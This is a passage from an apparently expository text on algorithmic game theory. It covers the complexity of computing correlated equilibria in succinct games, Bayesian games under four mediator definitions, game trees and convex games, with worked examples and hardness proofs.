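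The players have identical roles. If the algorithm starts with a ball centred at 0, it treats them identically at every step, so in each product distribution all three pick 1 with the same probability q. Stein and colleagues proved that the only mixture of such distributions that is a correlated equilibrium consists of a single distribution. In it, a player's expected payoff is 2q from picking 0 and 1 + 2q − 3q² from picking 1. These are equal when 3q² = 1, so q = 1/√3. Because q is irrational and the algorithm works with rational numbers, the algorithm can't produce this equilibrium however long it runs.

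The game does have rational correlated equilibria. For example, if two players pick 1 and the third picks 0, nobody gains by switching. Choosing uniformly at random among the three such outcomes treats the players alike, but the resulting distribution is not a mixture of distributions in which the players randomise independently, all with the same probabilities.

The mistake was the claim that the collected inequalities contradict one another. The ellipsoid method searches only inside its starting ball, which must be big enough to contain a solution if there is one. The required size depends on the length of the numbers in the inequalities, and these are longer in the averaged inequalities than in the original ones. The averaged inequalities may therefore have a common solution outside the ball. A bigger ball requires more precise rounding, which makes the numbers longer still, so the ball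 must be even bigger. In the three-player game, any finite collection of the averaged inequalities has a common solution, which moves farther away as the collection grows.

Stein and colleagues solved the problem for approximate equilibria by capping the weights at 1/ε. The algorithm then finds an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of the description and log(1/ε). Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw in 2010.

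### The repair

In *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown restored the exact result by replacing each averaged inequality with one of the original ones. If the weighted gains average 0 under a product distribution, at least one cell has weighted gains of 0 or less. The centre violates that cell's inequality, so that inequality can serve as the cut.

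The algorithm can't search a million cells for the right one, so it fixes the players' strategies one at a time. In Chicken, with the weights above, the average starts at 0. If Eli swerves, it becomes (3/4) · 2 + (1/4) · (−4) = 0.5, and if he races on, it becomes (3/4) · (−4) + (1/4) · 6 = −1.5. The algorithm picks the lower average, so it has Eli race on. The average then becomes −4 if Fyn swerves and 6 if Fyn races on, so the algorithm picks the cell in which Eli races on and Fyn swerves.

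Each average is a weighted mean of the averages obtained by fixing the next player's strategy, so at least one of those is no higher than the average before it. The polynomial expectation property makes each average quick to compute. With twenty towns, 40 such calculations are enough to find a suitable cell.

Every cut is now one of the dual's own inequalities, so the numbers do not get longer and the original starting ball is big enough. Because the procedure fixes the players' strategies in order, it treats players differently and can therefore find a rational equilibrium in the three-player game.

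The output is also simpler. It is a list of cells with rational probabilities, with at most one more entry than there are incentive inequalities. For the twenty towns, the list has at most 41 of the million cells. Checking such an equilibrium requires only the payoffs in the listed cells and in the cells reached from them when one player deviates.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow for small games. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the sum of the squares of the players' strategy counts. For twenty towns, this sum is 80 and its sixth power is about 260 billion, so the bound is of little use when the table has only a million cells. For 200 towns, the sixth power is about 3 × 10¹⁷, far less than the table's roughly 10⁶⁰ cells. Jiang and Leyton-Brown say that their estimates can be improved.

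The expectation property gives the algorithm information that would take many queries to collect one cell at a time. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2013) proves that an algorithm limited to querying the payoffs in individual cells needs exponentially many queries in the number of players to find an exact correlated equilibrium. If it can query expected payoffs under product distributions, a polynomial number is enough, as *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium* (2013) points out. Even with these queries, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many when the answers can contain exponentially small errors, according to *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013).

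### Any equilibrium or the best one

For succinct games, unlike games given as tables, finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff can be much harder than finding just one correlated equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best one is NP-hard in several classes where their algorithm finds an equilibrium, including congestion games and graphical games with a limited number of neighbours. Von Stengel had observed the same for polymatrix games.

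The proof for graphical games starts from a logical formula in which each clause has three variables. Each variable becomes a player who chooses "true" or "false" and always gets 0. Each clause becomes a player who names one of its variables and gets 1 if that variable's value makes the clause true. An equilibrium is easy to find, because any assignment of the variables gives one as long as each clause player names a variable that satisfies the clause, if there is one. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the best equilibrium gives every clause player 1; otherwise, no outcome does. Finding the best equilibrium therefore solves SAT.

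Maximising the total payoff changes the dual, so the Markov chains no longer help. The dual now has one more unknown, z, and for each cell, z must be at least the total payoff there minus the weighted gains from deviating. The chains can still make the weighted gains average 0, but that does not show that some cell violates this inequality. If all the weights are 0, for example, the algorithm has to decide whether any cell has a total payoff above z, which is already NP-hard in many of these games.

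Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, based a general test on this obstacle. The best correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time if an algorithm can quickly find a cell where the total payoff minus the weighted gains exceeds z, or show that there is none. They used it to solve polymatrix games whose links form a tree. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had already found polynomial-time algorithms for graphical games on tree-like graphs and for anonymous games, in which payoffs depend on how many others choose each strategy but not on who they are.

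Finding even a reasonably good equilibrium can be hard. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that in general it is NP-hard to tell whether a succinct game has an equilibrium with a higher total payoff than its worst one. The result holds for both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

The construction starts with a game in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any outcome has a total payoff of at least T. In the new game, the n players share that total equally, but each can also quit. If anyone quits, those who stay get nothing. In one version, a player who quits alone gets T/n, and if several quit, each of them gets T/n². Everyone quitting is an equilibrium with a total of T/n. No equilibrium has a lower total, because each player can always get at least T/n² by quitting.

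If some outcome of the original game has a total payoff of at least T, the best such outcome is also an equilibrium. Conversely, any equilibrium with a total payoff above T/n, a factor of n lower, must sometimes have everyone stay. When everyone stays, each player must average at least T/n, since otherwise that player would do better by quitting. Some outcome of the original game must therefore have a total payoff of at least T.

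Barman and Ligett use a randomised reduction to extend the theorem to approximate equilibria with inverse-polynomial error. They also give an algorithm that finds nearly optimal approximate correlated equilibria in aggregative games, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output in a Cournot market.

### Ten types instead of twenty players

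In the two-player Bayesian game with ten types and three actions per player, thirty probabilities per player are enough to compute expected payoffs, so the game has the polynomial expectation property in the sense that matters for Nash equilibrium. But it is not of polynomial type. Each player has 59,049 complete plans, and in a correlated equilibrium over these plans, no player can gain by switching from a recommended plan to another. This condition requires 59,049 × 59,048 incentive inequalities per player, or about 3.5 billion.

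The dual has one weight for each of these inequalities, so the ellipsoid method would run in seven billion dimensions. Even writing down the centre of the first ellipsoid would take time exponential in the number of types. Each player's Markov chain would have 59,049 states instead of two. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's bound on the length of the output also becomes useless, because it allows about seven billion cells while the normal form has only 3.5 billion.

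Adding a town to the graphical game adds two incentive inequalities, but adding a type to a player in the Bayesian game multiplies that player's inequalities by about nine. The linear program then has exponentially many unknowns and inequalities, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden knew of no standard technique for such programs. They listed computing a correlated equilibrium in games of this kind, including game trees and routing games with too many routes to write out, as an open problem.

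The method still applies to the agent form of a Bayesian game, but it gives a weaker equilibrium. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) adapts it to complete plans when players may use only certain deviations.

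## Correlated equilibrium in Bayesian games

When players have private types, "correlated equilibrium" has several meanings. A definition must specify what the mediator knows about the types, what each player hears and how a player can cheat. Forges (1993), in *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete information*, compared four definitions from the literature and showed that they are not equivalent. When the prior is listed in full, polynomial-time algorithms exist for three of the four kinds, but the complexity of the fourth, strategic-form equilibrium, in which the mediator recommends complete plans, is still open.

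### Four kinds of mediator

| Equilibrium | What the recommendations depend on | What a player hears | How a player can deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic form** | Chance | A complete plan, with an action for every type | Replace the plan |
| **Agent form** | Chance | The plan's action for their actual type | Replace the action |
| **Communication** | Chance and the types that players report | One action | Misreport the type, replace the action, or both |
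| **Bayesian solution** | Chance and the true types | One action | Replace the action |

Strategic-form and agent-form equilibria are both lotteries over complete plans. They differ only in what each player hears, which is her complete plan in the strategic form and just the action for her actual type in the agent form. In the earlier example of linked plans, Hana could work out where Gil was from her complete plan. If she heard only the action for her actual type, she would learn nothing about him. The linked plans are therefore an agent-form equilibrium but not a strategic-form one.

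Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, points out an oddity in the agent form. The mediator must know each player's type to announce only the relevant action, but a mediator who knows the types could also use them to choose the actions. A Bayesian solution allows this. *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (2009) describes two ways for messages to carry information about types. They can reflect outside events that also affect the types, or the players can report their types to the mediator. If the mediator relies on reports, the equilibrium must give players no incentive to lie about their types or to disobey the mediator.

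### A customer or a thief

Quin has a parcel to sell and waits at the north or south gate of a park. Rosa is equally likely to be a customer or a thief, and only she knows which. She can go to either gate or stay at home. The payoffs, Rosa's first, are:

| Rosa's type | Same gate as Quin | Other gate | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Thief** | 1, −1 | −3, 0 | 0, 0 |

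In the agent form, the mediator can toss a coin to pick a gate, send Quin there, and tell a customer to go to the same gate and a thief to stay home. A thief does not know how the coin landed, so her expected payoff from going to a gate would be (1 − 3)/2 = −1. Quin always meets the customer and never the thief, so his expected payoff is 1/2. He cannot do better, because he gains only from customers. This lottery is also a Bayesian solution.

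It is not a strategic-form equilibrium. If Rosa's plan is "customer: north; thief: home", she knows that Quin is at the north gate, and as a thief she would go there. The mediator must therefore give her less reliable information. Let m be the probability, given her plan, that Quin is at the gate where he is more likely to be. A customer goes to that gate. A thief who goes there gets m − 3(1 − m) = 4m − 3 on average, so she goes if m is above 3/4. Quin then gains from customers as often as he loses to thieves, and averages 0. If m is at most 3/4, he averages at most m/2, which is at most 3/8. The mediator can achieve 3/8 by sending customers to Quin's gate three-quarters of the time and telling thieves to stay at home.

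A communication equilibrium also gives Quin an average payoff of at most 3/8. A thief can claim to be a customer and go wherever the mediator sends her. If customers meet Quin with probability M, this lie gives her an expected payoff of 4M − 3, so she must get at least as much by being honest. Quin loses at least what the thief gains, so his average payoff is at most (M − (4M − 3))/2 = 3(1 − M)/2. This is at most 3/8 when M is 3/4 or higher. When M is lower, his average payoff is at most M/2, which is below 3/8.

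In other games, communication achieves more than the agent form. Suppose Sam and Tess each have type A or B, with all four combinations equally likely, and each chooses 0 or 1. Both get 1 if their choices match, except that if both have type B, they get 1 only if their choices differ. No pair of plans lets them win in all four cases, because to win whenever at least one player has type A, both types of both players must make the same choice, and the players then lose when both have type B. With a lottery over plans, they therefore win at most 3/4 of the time. A mediator who hears both types can always recommend a winning pair of choices, and since the players always win, neither has a reason to lie. Fujii uses the same pattern of matches as an example of behaviour that no lottery over plans can produce.

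| Equilibrium | Quin's highest expected payoff | Sam and Tess's highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic form** | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| **Agent form** | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| **Communication** | 3/8 | 1 |
| **Bayesian solution** | 1/2 | 1 |

### How the four sets overlap

Fujii compares the definitions by the probabilities of the players' actions for each combination of types. By this measure, every strategic-form equilibrium is both an agent-form and a communication equilibrium, and every equilibrium of either of those kinds is a Bayesian solution. The same inclusions hold for approximate equilibria with the same error. Strategic-form equilibria are communication equilibria because a player who sees a complete plan can imitate any lie by looking up another type's recommendation in the plan instead of reporting that type.

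A communication equilibrium can also be an agent-form correlated equilibrium without being a strategic-form correlated equilibrium. In Fujii's example, the mediator draws a number from 1 to 4 uniformly at random and tells player 2 to pick it. Player 1 has three equally likely types. The first type can pass, for a payoff of 1/2, or guess the number, for a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second type's recommendation reveals whether the number is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the third type's reveals whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}.

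In a communication equilibrium, the first type can discover only one of these recommendations by lying. A guess would then be right half the time, so its expected payoff would be no higher than that of passing. A player who sees the complete plan knows both recommendations and therefore the number. Player 1's average payoff over the three types would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, so the players would not obey complete plans.

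If the mediator draws each player's action independently, using only that player's type, all four definitions reduce to Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Every Bayesian game therefore has at least one equilibrium of each kind.

Forges also asked which definition best expresses rational behaviour. In 1987 Aumann had shown that correlated equilibrium describes how players behave if they share a prior and each maximises their own expected payoff. Forges extended this result to Bayesian games and found that the agent form fits Aumann's framework. She also concluded that the definitions are equivalent in models that do not fix the players' types in advance. Her *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006) re-examines some of the definitions because of a mistake in the earlier paper.

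### Finding an agent-form equilibrium

In the agent form, every type is a separate player, so the game has polynomial type. With two players, ten types each and three actions, there are twenty agents with 3 · 2 = 6 incentive inequalities each, or 120 in total. When the agents randomise independently, each one's expected payoff is a sum over the listed combinations of types and actions, so the game also has the polynomial expectation property. The repaired version of ellipsoid against hope therefore finds an exact agent-form equilibrium in polynomial time. In the example, this equilibrium gives positive probability to at most 121 of the 3.5 billion pairs of plans.

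### A linear program for communication equilibrium

A communication equilibrium needs no plans at all. Let π(a, c | t, s) be the probability that the mediator recommends action a to player 1 and c to player 2 when they report types t and s. For player 1, define

G(t, r, a, b) = Σ p(t, s) · π(a, c | r, s) · u₁(t, s, b, c),

summing over player 2's types s and actions c. This is the part of player 1's expected payoff that comes from having type t, reporting r, hearing a and playing b. The payoff depends on the true type t, but the recommendation depends on the reported type r.

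A player who lies can reply differently to each recommendation. With three actions there are 3³ = 27 rules for doing so, and the number grows exponentially with the number of actions. As in the program for zero-sum games, extra variables remove the need to list these rules. Let w(t, r, a) stand for the most that type t can get from the cases in which it reports r and hears a. The constraints are:

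- w(t, r, a) ≥ G(t, r, a, b), for all types t and r and all actions a and b;
- Σ G(t, t, a, a) ≥ Σ w(t, r, a), summing over a, for all types t and r;
- the corresponding inequalities for player 2;
- π(a, c | t, s) ≥ 0, and Σ π(a, c | t, s) = 1 for all types t and s, summing over a and c.

The second constraint compares honesty and obedience with the best possible lie. Its r = t case covers a player who reports truthfully but disobeys.

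With ten types and three actions per player, the program has 900 probabilities, 600 extra variables, 2,000 incentive inequalities and 100 equations. An ordinary linear-programming algorithm solves it in polynomial time and can also maximise the players' total payoff. A Bayesian solution is simpler to compute because players cannot lie about their types. The only incentive constraints are G(t, t, a, a) ≥ G(t, t, a, b) for each player, which gives 120 inequalities in total.

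The explicit description of a game with many players is too long to write out, so Fujii studies games in which an algorithm can only query individual payoffs and sample types from the prior. His algorithm simulates players who learn by repeated play and, with high probability, finds an approximate communication equilibrium in polynomial time. This equilibrium is always a lottery over plans, so it is also an approximate agent-form equilibrium.

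The same approach did not give Fujii an efficient algorithm for the strategic form, because his bound on the players' regret grew exponentially with the number of types. He left open whether any algorithm can find an approximate strategic-form equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε.

### The strategic form as a game tree

A Bayesian game with an explicit prior is a small game tree. Chance first picks a combination of types, and then each player moves once, knowing only their own type. If two players each have ten types and three actions, the tree has 100 nodes after the chance move, 300 after the first player's move, and 900 final positions. Each player has ten information sets, one for each type. The players have perfect recall because they have no earlier moves to forget. A pure strategy in the tree is a complete plan, with an action for each type, so a strategic-form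 equilibrium of the Bayesian game is the same as a normal-form correlated equilibrium of the tree.

Cheval, Horn and colleagues proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (November 2026) that finding an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium is in PPAD for every game tree with perfect recall and any number of players. The result, which they derived interactively with OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, applies directly to Bayesian games with an explicit prior.

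For two players, membership in PPAD follows from older results. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is already in PPAD, every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and each player's strategy can be written as a lottery over a short list of plans. With three or more players, a game's exact Nash equilibria may all involve irrational numbers. Cheval and colleagues showed that an exact correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities over a short list of plans always exists, and that it can be found from an approximate Nash equilibrium.

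### From approximate Nash to exact correlated equilibrium

Consider three players with ten types and three actions each. The proof has four steps.

The algorithm first finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, which consists of independent strategies from which no player can gain more than a tiny ε by deviating alone. Etessami proved in 2021 that finding one is in PPAD for game trees, even if ε is exponentially small.

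The equilibrium specifies action probabilities for each type, but the mediator must recommend complete plans. In a Bayesian game, the mediator can use a single random number to turn these probabilities into a lottery over a few plans. Suppose Hana's first type should choose football with probability 1/2 and her second type with probability 1/3. The mediator draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and assigns football to each type whose probability is above that number. The plan is FF if the number is below 1/3, FO if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and OO if it is higher.

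With three actions, each type divides the interval at two points. Ten types give at most 20 division points, so each player needs at most 21 of their 59,049 plans. For general trees, Cheval and colleagues adapt a method by Koller and Megiddo. A player's plan reveals nothing about the other players, because the players still randomise independently, so the result is an approximate correlated equilibrium.

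Three lists of 21 plans give 9,261 combinations. With many players, the number of combinations can be far larger than the size of the game's description, so the algorithm needs a shorter list of combinations.

When a player hears a particular plan, the gain from switching to another depends only on how much better or worse each type would do with each of its two other actions. This takes 20 numbers per plan, or 3 · 21 · 20 = 1,260 numbers in total. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in 1,260 dimensions is also an average of at most 1,261 of those points. Some lottery over at most 1,261 combinations therefore gives the same gains from switching as the original lottery. The algorithm builds this lottery by adding one player at a time and shortening the list of combinations after each addition, so it never writes out all the combinations.

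To get exact probabilities, the algorithm now keeps the 1,261 combinations, discards their probabilities, and uses a linear program to find new ones that minimize the largest possible gain, t. Each recommended plan has 59,048 alternatives, but the best one can be found by choosing an action separately for each type, so the program uses one extra variable per type instead of listing every alternative.

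The smallest t is a coordinate of the solution to a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. This limits the size of its denominator, so t is either exactly 0 or at least

η = 1/((K + 1)B)^(K+1),

where K is the maximum length of the list, here 1,261, and B is the product of the denominators of all the probabilities and payoffs in the game, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm sets ε = η/2 in the first step. The approximate equilibrium then shows that t is at most η/2, so t must be 0. The linear program therefore finds an exact correlated equilibrium on the same list of plans.

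If all 1,000 combinations of types are equally likely and every payoff is 0 or 1, the required accuracy ε has about 3.8 million zeros after the decimal point. The number of zeros is still polynomial in the length of the game's description, which is all that membership in PPAD requires.

The extreme accuracy also compensates for a weak measure of error. The proof limits only what a player could gain by replacing a single recommended plan. As Fujii notes, a uniform lottery over all plans always has a small error by this measure, because it recommends each plan so rarely. With 59,049 plans per player, its error is at most 1/59,049, even if the players would gain a great deal by replacing every plan. An error as small as η/2 on a short list rules out such a large gain.

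### Hardness when the list must be short

Membership in PPAD does not show that the problem is hard. Cheval and colleagues proved a matching hardness result for two-player trees, but only when the equilibrium must use a limited number of pairs of plans. Let dᵢ be the number of coordinates of player i's strategy that can vary freely, and let |V| be the number of nodes in the tree. Finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete under either of two limits:

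- at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) pairs of plans;
- at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) or ⌊|V|²/36⌋ pairs, whichever is larger.

Every two-player tree has an equilibrium within these limits. For the two-player game with ten types and three actions, d₁ and d₂ are both 20, so the first limit is 21² = 441 pairs. The expression ⌊|V|²/36⌋ would be too small for some trees by itself. For example, a tree for matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, has seven nodes. The expression would therefore allow only one pair of plans, but the game has no pure equilibrium.

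The hardness proof starts with an r × r payoff table for which finding a Nash equilibrium to within 1/r is PPAD-hard. A public coin flip determines whether the players play the game in this table or a number game. In the number game, each player picks one of m numbers. Player 1 wins if the numbers match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

In any correlated equilibrium, each player must find all m of the opponent's numbers equally likely, even after seeing their own complete plan. Otherwise player 1 could match more often than 1/m of the time, or player 2 could be matched less often. Every pair of numbers must therefore occur, which takes at least m² pairs of plans. If r = 10, the construction uses m = 8,192, so the number game needs 67.1 million pairs, and the first limit allows 67.3 million. This leaves almost no room to correlate the players' actions in the table game. By an argument from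 information theory, those actions are nearly independent and form a Nash equilibrium to within about 0.033, well below the required 0.1.

Without the limit, the same games are easy to solve. A linear program finds a correlated equilibrium of the table game, and the mediator can add two independent random numbers. For r = 10, the table game has a correlated equilibrium with at most 181 cells, so 181m² pairs of plans are enough for the whole game. But even an equilibrium with two cells would need 2m² pairs, about twice the limit. The theorem is therefore about how hard it is to find a *short* equilibrium. Cheval and colleagues leave open whether the problem is PPAD-hard with a looser limit or no limit.

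### Whether the hard trees are Bayesian games

The hard trees, as constructed, are not Bayesian games, in which each player moves only once. The players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, and the game stops as soon as their digits differ, so with 8,192 numbers a player may have to move 13 times. Choosing digit by digit keeps the tree small, at about 6m nodes.

The proof, however, depends only on the final numbers, so the players could name them in a single move. This gives a Bayesian game in which each player has two types, one for the table game and one for the number game, and the prior always gives both players the same type. Since d₁ and d₂ stay the same, hardness under the first limit also holds for two-player Bayesian games, provided different types can have different numbers of actions. The argument for the second limit fails here because a tree with a single move per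 player has more than m² nodes, so ⌊|V|²/36⌋ would permit far more pairs of plans than the proof allows.

These Bayesian games do not show that succinct description makes the problem hard, because the table of complete plans is polynomial in the length of the description. With two types and r = 10, for example, each player has 8,192 · 10 = 81,920 plans. Solving the ordinary linear program over this table gives a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, though that equilibrium may not be short.

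Anagnostides and colleagues prove a stronger hardness result for general polytope games, which the next section describes. In the version of 17 November 2026, they say the main question they leave open concerns structured classes such as game trees and Bayesian games. So finding an exact strategic-form equilibrium of a Bayesian game is no harder than PPAD, but nobody has proved that it is PPAD-hard or found a polynomial-time algorithm. Learning algorithms can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed error.

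### The best equilibrium

Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is harder. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) shows that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a game tree with several players and perfect recall has a normal-form correlated equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given threshold, even if the threshold is fixed. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains NP.

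The best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium in games given as tables. It is harder to find in games given as trees, unless PSPACE equals ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. In a 2026 preprint, Horn strengthened the lower bound for trees with chance moves by proving that the threshold problem is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P equals NP.

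The upper bound also applies to Bayesian games, because they are trees with a chance move. An exponential-time algorithm can write out the table of complete plans and solve the linear program. The PSPACE and EXP lower bounds do not automatically apply, because they concern general trees, where players can move many times.

A simpler argument proves NP-hardness for two-player Bayesian games. It uses the graph-colouring game of Austrin and colleagues without the coins, so both players get 0 when their colours conflict and 1 otherwise. If the graph has a valid colouring, both players can follow it and always get 1, so this is an equilibrium. If it has none, every pair of plans produces a conflict for some pair of types, so no lottery over plans can give an average payoff of 1. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether the best total payoff is 2, for both strategic-form and agent-form equilibria.

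For the agent form, the threshold problem is also in NP, because some best equilibrium uses only a short list of plan pairs, one plan per player, which a computer can check quickly. If each player has ten types and three actions, 121 pairs are enough. This argument does not work for the strategic form, which has an incentive inequality for every pair of a player's own plans. Its threshold problem for Bayesian games is NP-hard and can be solved in exponential time, but these bounds do not settle its exact complexity.

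The communication equilibrium and the Bayesian solution with the highest total payoff are still easy to find, because total payoff can be added as the objective of their linear programs. In the colouring game, a mediator who knows both vertices can name two suitable colours even if the whole graph has no valid colouring.

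## Correlated equilibrium in convex games

In a convex game, a mediator recommends a point in each player's strategy set, such as a quantity for each firm in the Cournot duopoly. The distribution of recommendations is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain from any rule that replaces each recommended point with another. The mediator can recommend infinitely many points and a player can switch to infinitely many, so the linear program would have infinitely many unknowns and inequalities. Ellipsoid against hope would need infinitely many weights, one for each deviation.

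Finding a correlated equilibrium in a convex game is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. By Rosen's theorem, every convex game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses a single point, and a mediator who always recommends those points produces a correlated equilibrium. The open question was whether allowing correlation makes an equilibrium easier to find.

In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved a hardness result for games in which two players each choose a point in a d-dimensional cube and each payoff is quadratic in the player's own choice. For every exponent C, there is an exponent c such that finding a correlated equilibrium with at most d^C outcomes in its support and an error of at most d^(−c) is PPAD-hard.

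### Why convexity was an obstacle

Proofs that Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to find represent each variable of a circuit by a probability or coordinate, and use the players' incentives to force it to the right value. This method fails for correlated equilibria because their set is convex. Suppose a circuit has two valid assignments, one with u = 0 and v = 1 and the other with u = 1 and v = 0. A mediator can toss a coin to choose between the two corresponding equilibria. Each variable then averages 1/2, and those averages may violate the circuit's gates.

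Looking at a single recommended outcome instead of the average does not solve the problem, because that outcome may not be an equilibrium by itself. In Chicken, for example, a mediator can sometimes recommend that both players swerve, which is not an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues knew of no technique for proving PPAD-hardness when the set of solutions is convex.

In the first version of that paper, from May 2026, they avoided the obstacle by using contractions, which are maps that bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, so there are no different solutions to average. They proved that finding a correlated equilibrium is at least as hard as finding this fixed point. Researchers believe the contraction problem is hard, but it belongs to CLS, a subclass of PPAD, so it may be easier than End-of-Line. The October result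 closes this gap.

### Fixed sets

The new proof relaxes fixed points to fixed sets. A fixed set of a map f is a finite, non-empty set S in which every point is a weighted average of the images of points in S. In symbols, S ⊆ conv f(S), where conv f(S) is the set of all weighted averages of points in f(S).

Let f rotate a square by 90 degrees about its centre. The centre is the only fixed point, but the four corners form a fixed set because f maps each corner to the next. Any cycle is a fixed set for the same reason.

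A fixed set need not be a cycle. On the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = 4x − 3/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The points 3/8 and 5/8 have images 0 and 1, and

3/8 = (5/8) · 0 + (3/8) · 1, and 5/8 = (3/8) · 0 + (5/8) · 1.

So {3/8, 5/8} is a fixed set, although f moves both points by 3/8 and sends neither to the other.

The weights define a Markov chain that jumps from each point to the points whose images appear in its weighted average. In an ε-fixed set, the distance between a point and its weighted average of images is at most ε on average under a stationary distribution of the chain. Distance is the square root of the average squared difference between coordinates, so no two points of the cube are more than 1 apart in any dimension.

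The only exact fixed set of a contraction is the fixed point alone. In any other fixed set, the point farthest from the fixed point would have to be an average of images that are all closer to the fixed point than it is, which is impossible. Other maps can have much larger fixed sets, and it was not obvious that finding one would be hard.

A polynomial-time algorithm can find a distribution for which the average of f(x) equals the average of x. Every fixed set has such a distribution, but this condition is slightly weaker, because the points of such a distribution need not form a fixed set. For example, if f(x) = x/2 on the interval from −1 to 1, the distribution that gives −1 and 1 equal probability meets the condition. Its points do not form a fixed set, because their images are −1/2 and 1/2, and no average of these equals 1. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the points of a distribution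 form a fixed set, with that distribution stationary, exactly when the average of Q(f(x)) is at least the average of Q(x) for every convex function Q. The example fails this test for Q(x) = x², which has an average of 1 before the map and 1/4 after it.

### The imitation game

To connect fixed sets with equilibria, take any map f of the cube to itself. Player 1 chooses x, player 2 chooses y, and their payoffs are

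u₁(x, y) = −‖x − y‖² and u₂(x, y) = −‖y − f(x)‖².

As in the copying game used for Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses x to match player 2's choice y, and player 2 chooses y to match f(x). In a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, x = y and y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f.

Now suppose a mediator recommends x to player 1. Player 1 then learns something about y, but not necessarily its exact value. Let m be the average of y given the recommendation. The point m has the smallest expected squared distance from y, and switching from x to m raises player 1's expected payoff by ‖x − m‖². In a correlated equilibrium this gain is 0, so x = m. By the same argument, each y is the average of f(x) given that the mediator recommends y to player 2.

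Every recommended x is therefore an average of points y, and each y is an average of images f(x′) of points that the mediator might recommend to player 1. So player 1's recommended points form a fixed set. The corresponding chain draws y from the mediator's distribution conditional on x, then x′ from its distribution conditional on y, which leaves the distribution of x unchanged. If the players can gain at most ε by deviating, each of the two averages contributes an error of at most √ε, so the points form a 2√ε-fixed set.

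For the map f(x) = 4x − 3/2, cut off at 0 and 1, the following distribution is a correlated equilibrium:

| | y = 1/4 | y = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 3/8** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **x = 5/8** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If player 1 hears 5/8, then y is 3/4 with probability 3/4 and 1/4 with probability 1/4, so y averages 5/8. If player 2 hears 3/4, then f(x) is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, so f(x) averages 3/4. The other two recommendations work the same way. None of the recommended points is a fixed point of f.

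Some fixed sets, such as the four corners of the turning square, do not come from any correlated equilibrium of the imitation game. A corner is not an average of other points in the square, so if player 1 is recommended a corner, player 1 would have to be certain that player 2 was recommended the same one. If player 2 is recommended a corner, player 2 would have to be certain that player 1 was recommended the corner before it. These requirements conflict. The hardness proof needs only the other direction, from equilibria to fixed sets.

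### Damping the map

It remains to show that finding a small fixed set is as hard as finding a fixed point. The first step is to damp the map, by moving each point only a fraction α of the way towards its image:

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x).

Damping does not change the fixed points. With α = 0.1, the damped quarter turn moves every point of the square about 9% closer to the centre, so the corners spiral inwards and the centre is the only fixed set.

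In general, damping eliminates short cycles except near fixed points. In a cycle of k points under f_α, each step has length at most α, so all the points lie within kα of each other. If f stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the displacements f(x) − x at any two of these points differ by at most (L + 1)kα. The displacements add up to zero because the cycle returns to its start, so each has length at most (L + 1)kα. For a quarter turn, L = 1, so α = 0.0125 guarantees that f moves every point in a cycle of up to four points by at most 0.1.

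This argument fails for other fixed sets, whose points can be far apart at every scale. With α = 0.01, the damped version of f(x) = 4x − 3/2 sends 3/8 to 0.37125 and 5/8 to 0.62875. Both points lie between these images, so {3/8, 5/8} is still a fixed set. However, when each point is written as a weighted average of the two images, the weight on its own image rises from 0.625 under f to about 0.985 under the damped version.

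### Several scales at once

Anagnostides and colleagues exploit this difference by applying f to several copies of the cube at once, with a different α for each copy. The combined map g acts on points made up of one point from each copy. Expressing such a point as an average of images requires the same weights in every copy, so a fixed set of g must work at every scale at once.

Suppose there are two copies, with α = 1 and α = 0.01, and each has a fixed set of two points symmetric about 1/2. Let w be the weight on each point's own image.

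- If w is below 0.985, the weights do not suit the damped copy unless both points there are 1/2, which is a fixed point.
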